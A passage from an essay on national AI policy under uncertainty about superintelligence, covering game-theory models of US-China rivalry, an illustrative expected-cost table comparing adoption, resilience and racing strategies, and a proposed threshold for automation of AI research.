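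*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different series of games. In the simplest one, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. The possibility of "wonder weapons" or a pre-emptive strike makes matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries. Both models assume that leaders recognise such dangers, so the similar results are not evidence that real leaders do.

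### The cost of preparing for the wrong future

If a government prepares for superintelligence and AI levels off, it will have spent too much on giant training runs and too little on using the AI it has. Its secrecy will have slowed adoption at home, and its export controls will have deprived its companies of customers and encouraged China to build a chip industry. A country can recover from all of that, but not so easily from a war, which a crash programme for superintelligence might provoke even if it had no chance of success.

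A government that prepares for a plateau and gets superintelligence instead could suffer much more. It would have sold its rival the chips that now power the rival's research, left its own models easy to steal, and made no plan for losing control of them. If progress were fast, it might have only months to correct these mistakes.

The following costs are invented, but they show how the choice depends on the probability of superintelligence, $p$.

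| Policy | Cost if AI levels off | Cost if superintelligence arrives | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on adoption and exports | 0 | 100 | $100p$ |
| Build resilience and keep controls on chips | 5 | 60 | $5 + 55p$ |
| Race for superintelligence | 20 | 50 | $20 + 30p$ |

With these numbers, resilience has the lowest expected cost when $p$ is between about 11% and 60%, so officials could disagree greatly about the ceiling and still support the same policy. But if the government was confident that it could control the AI and avoid a war, it might put the cost of racing when superintelligence arrived at only 30. Racing would then become the best choice once $p$ passed 33%. The best policy can therefore depend as much on confidence about control as on expectations about the ceiling.

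Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends measures that governments would have little reason to regret if they turned out to be unnecessary. One is to decide in advance how much automation of AI research would be too dangerous. If automation passed that threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of the AI they already had. Officials would need to prepare now, because they can't measure how automated a company's research is without expertise and access to information. If AI levelled off below the threshold, companies could carry on as before, and the government would have paid only for the preparation.
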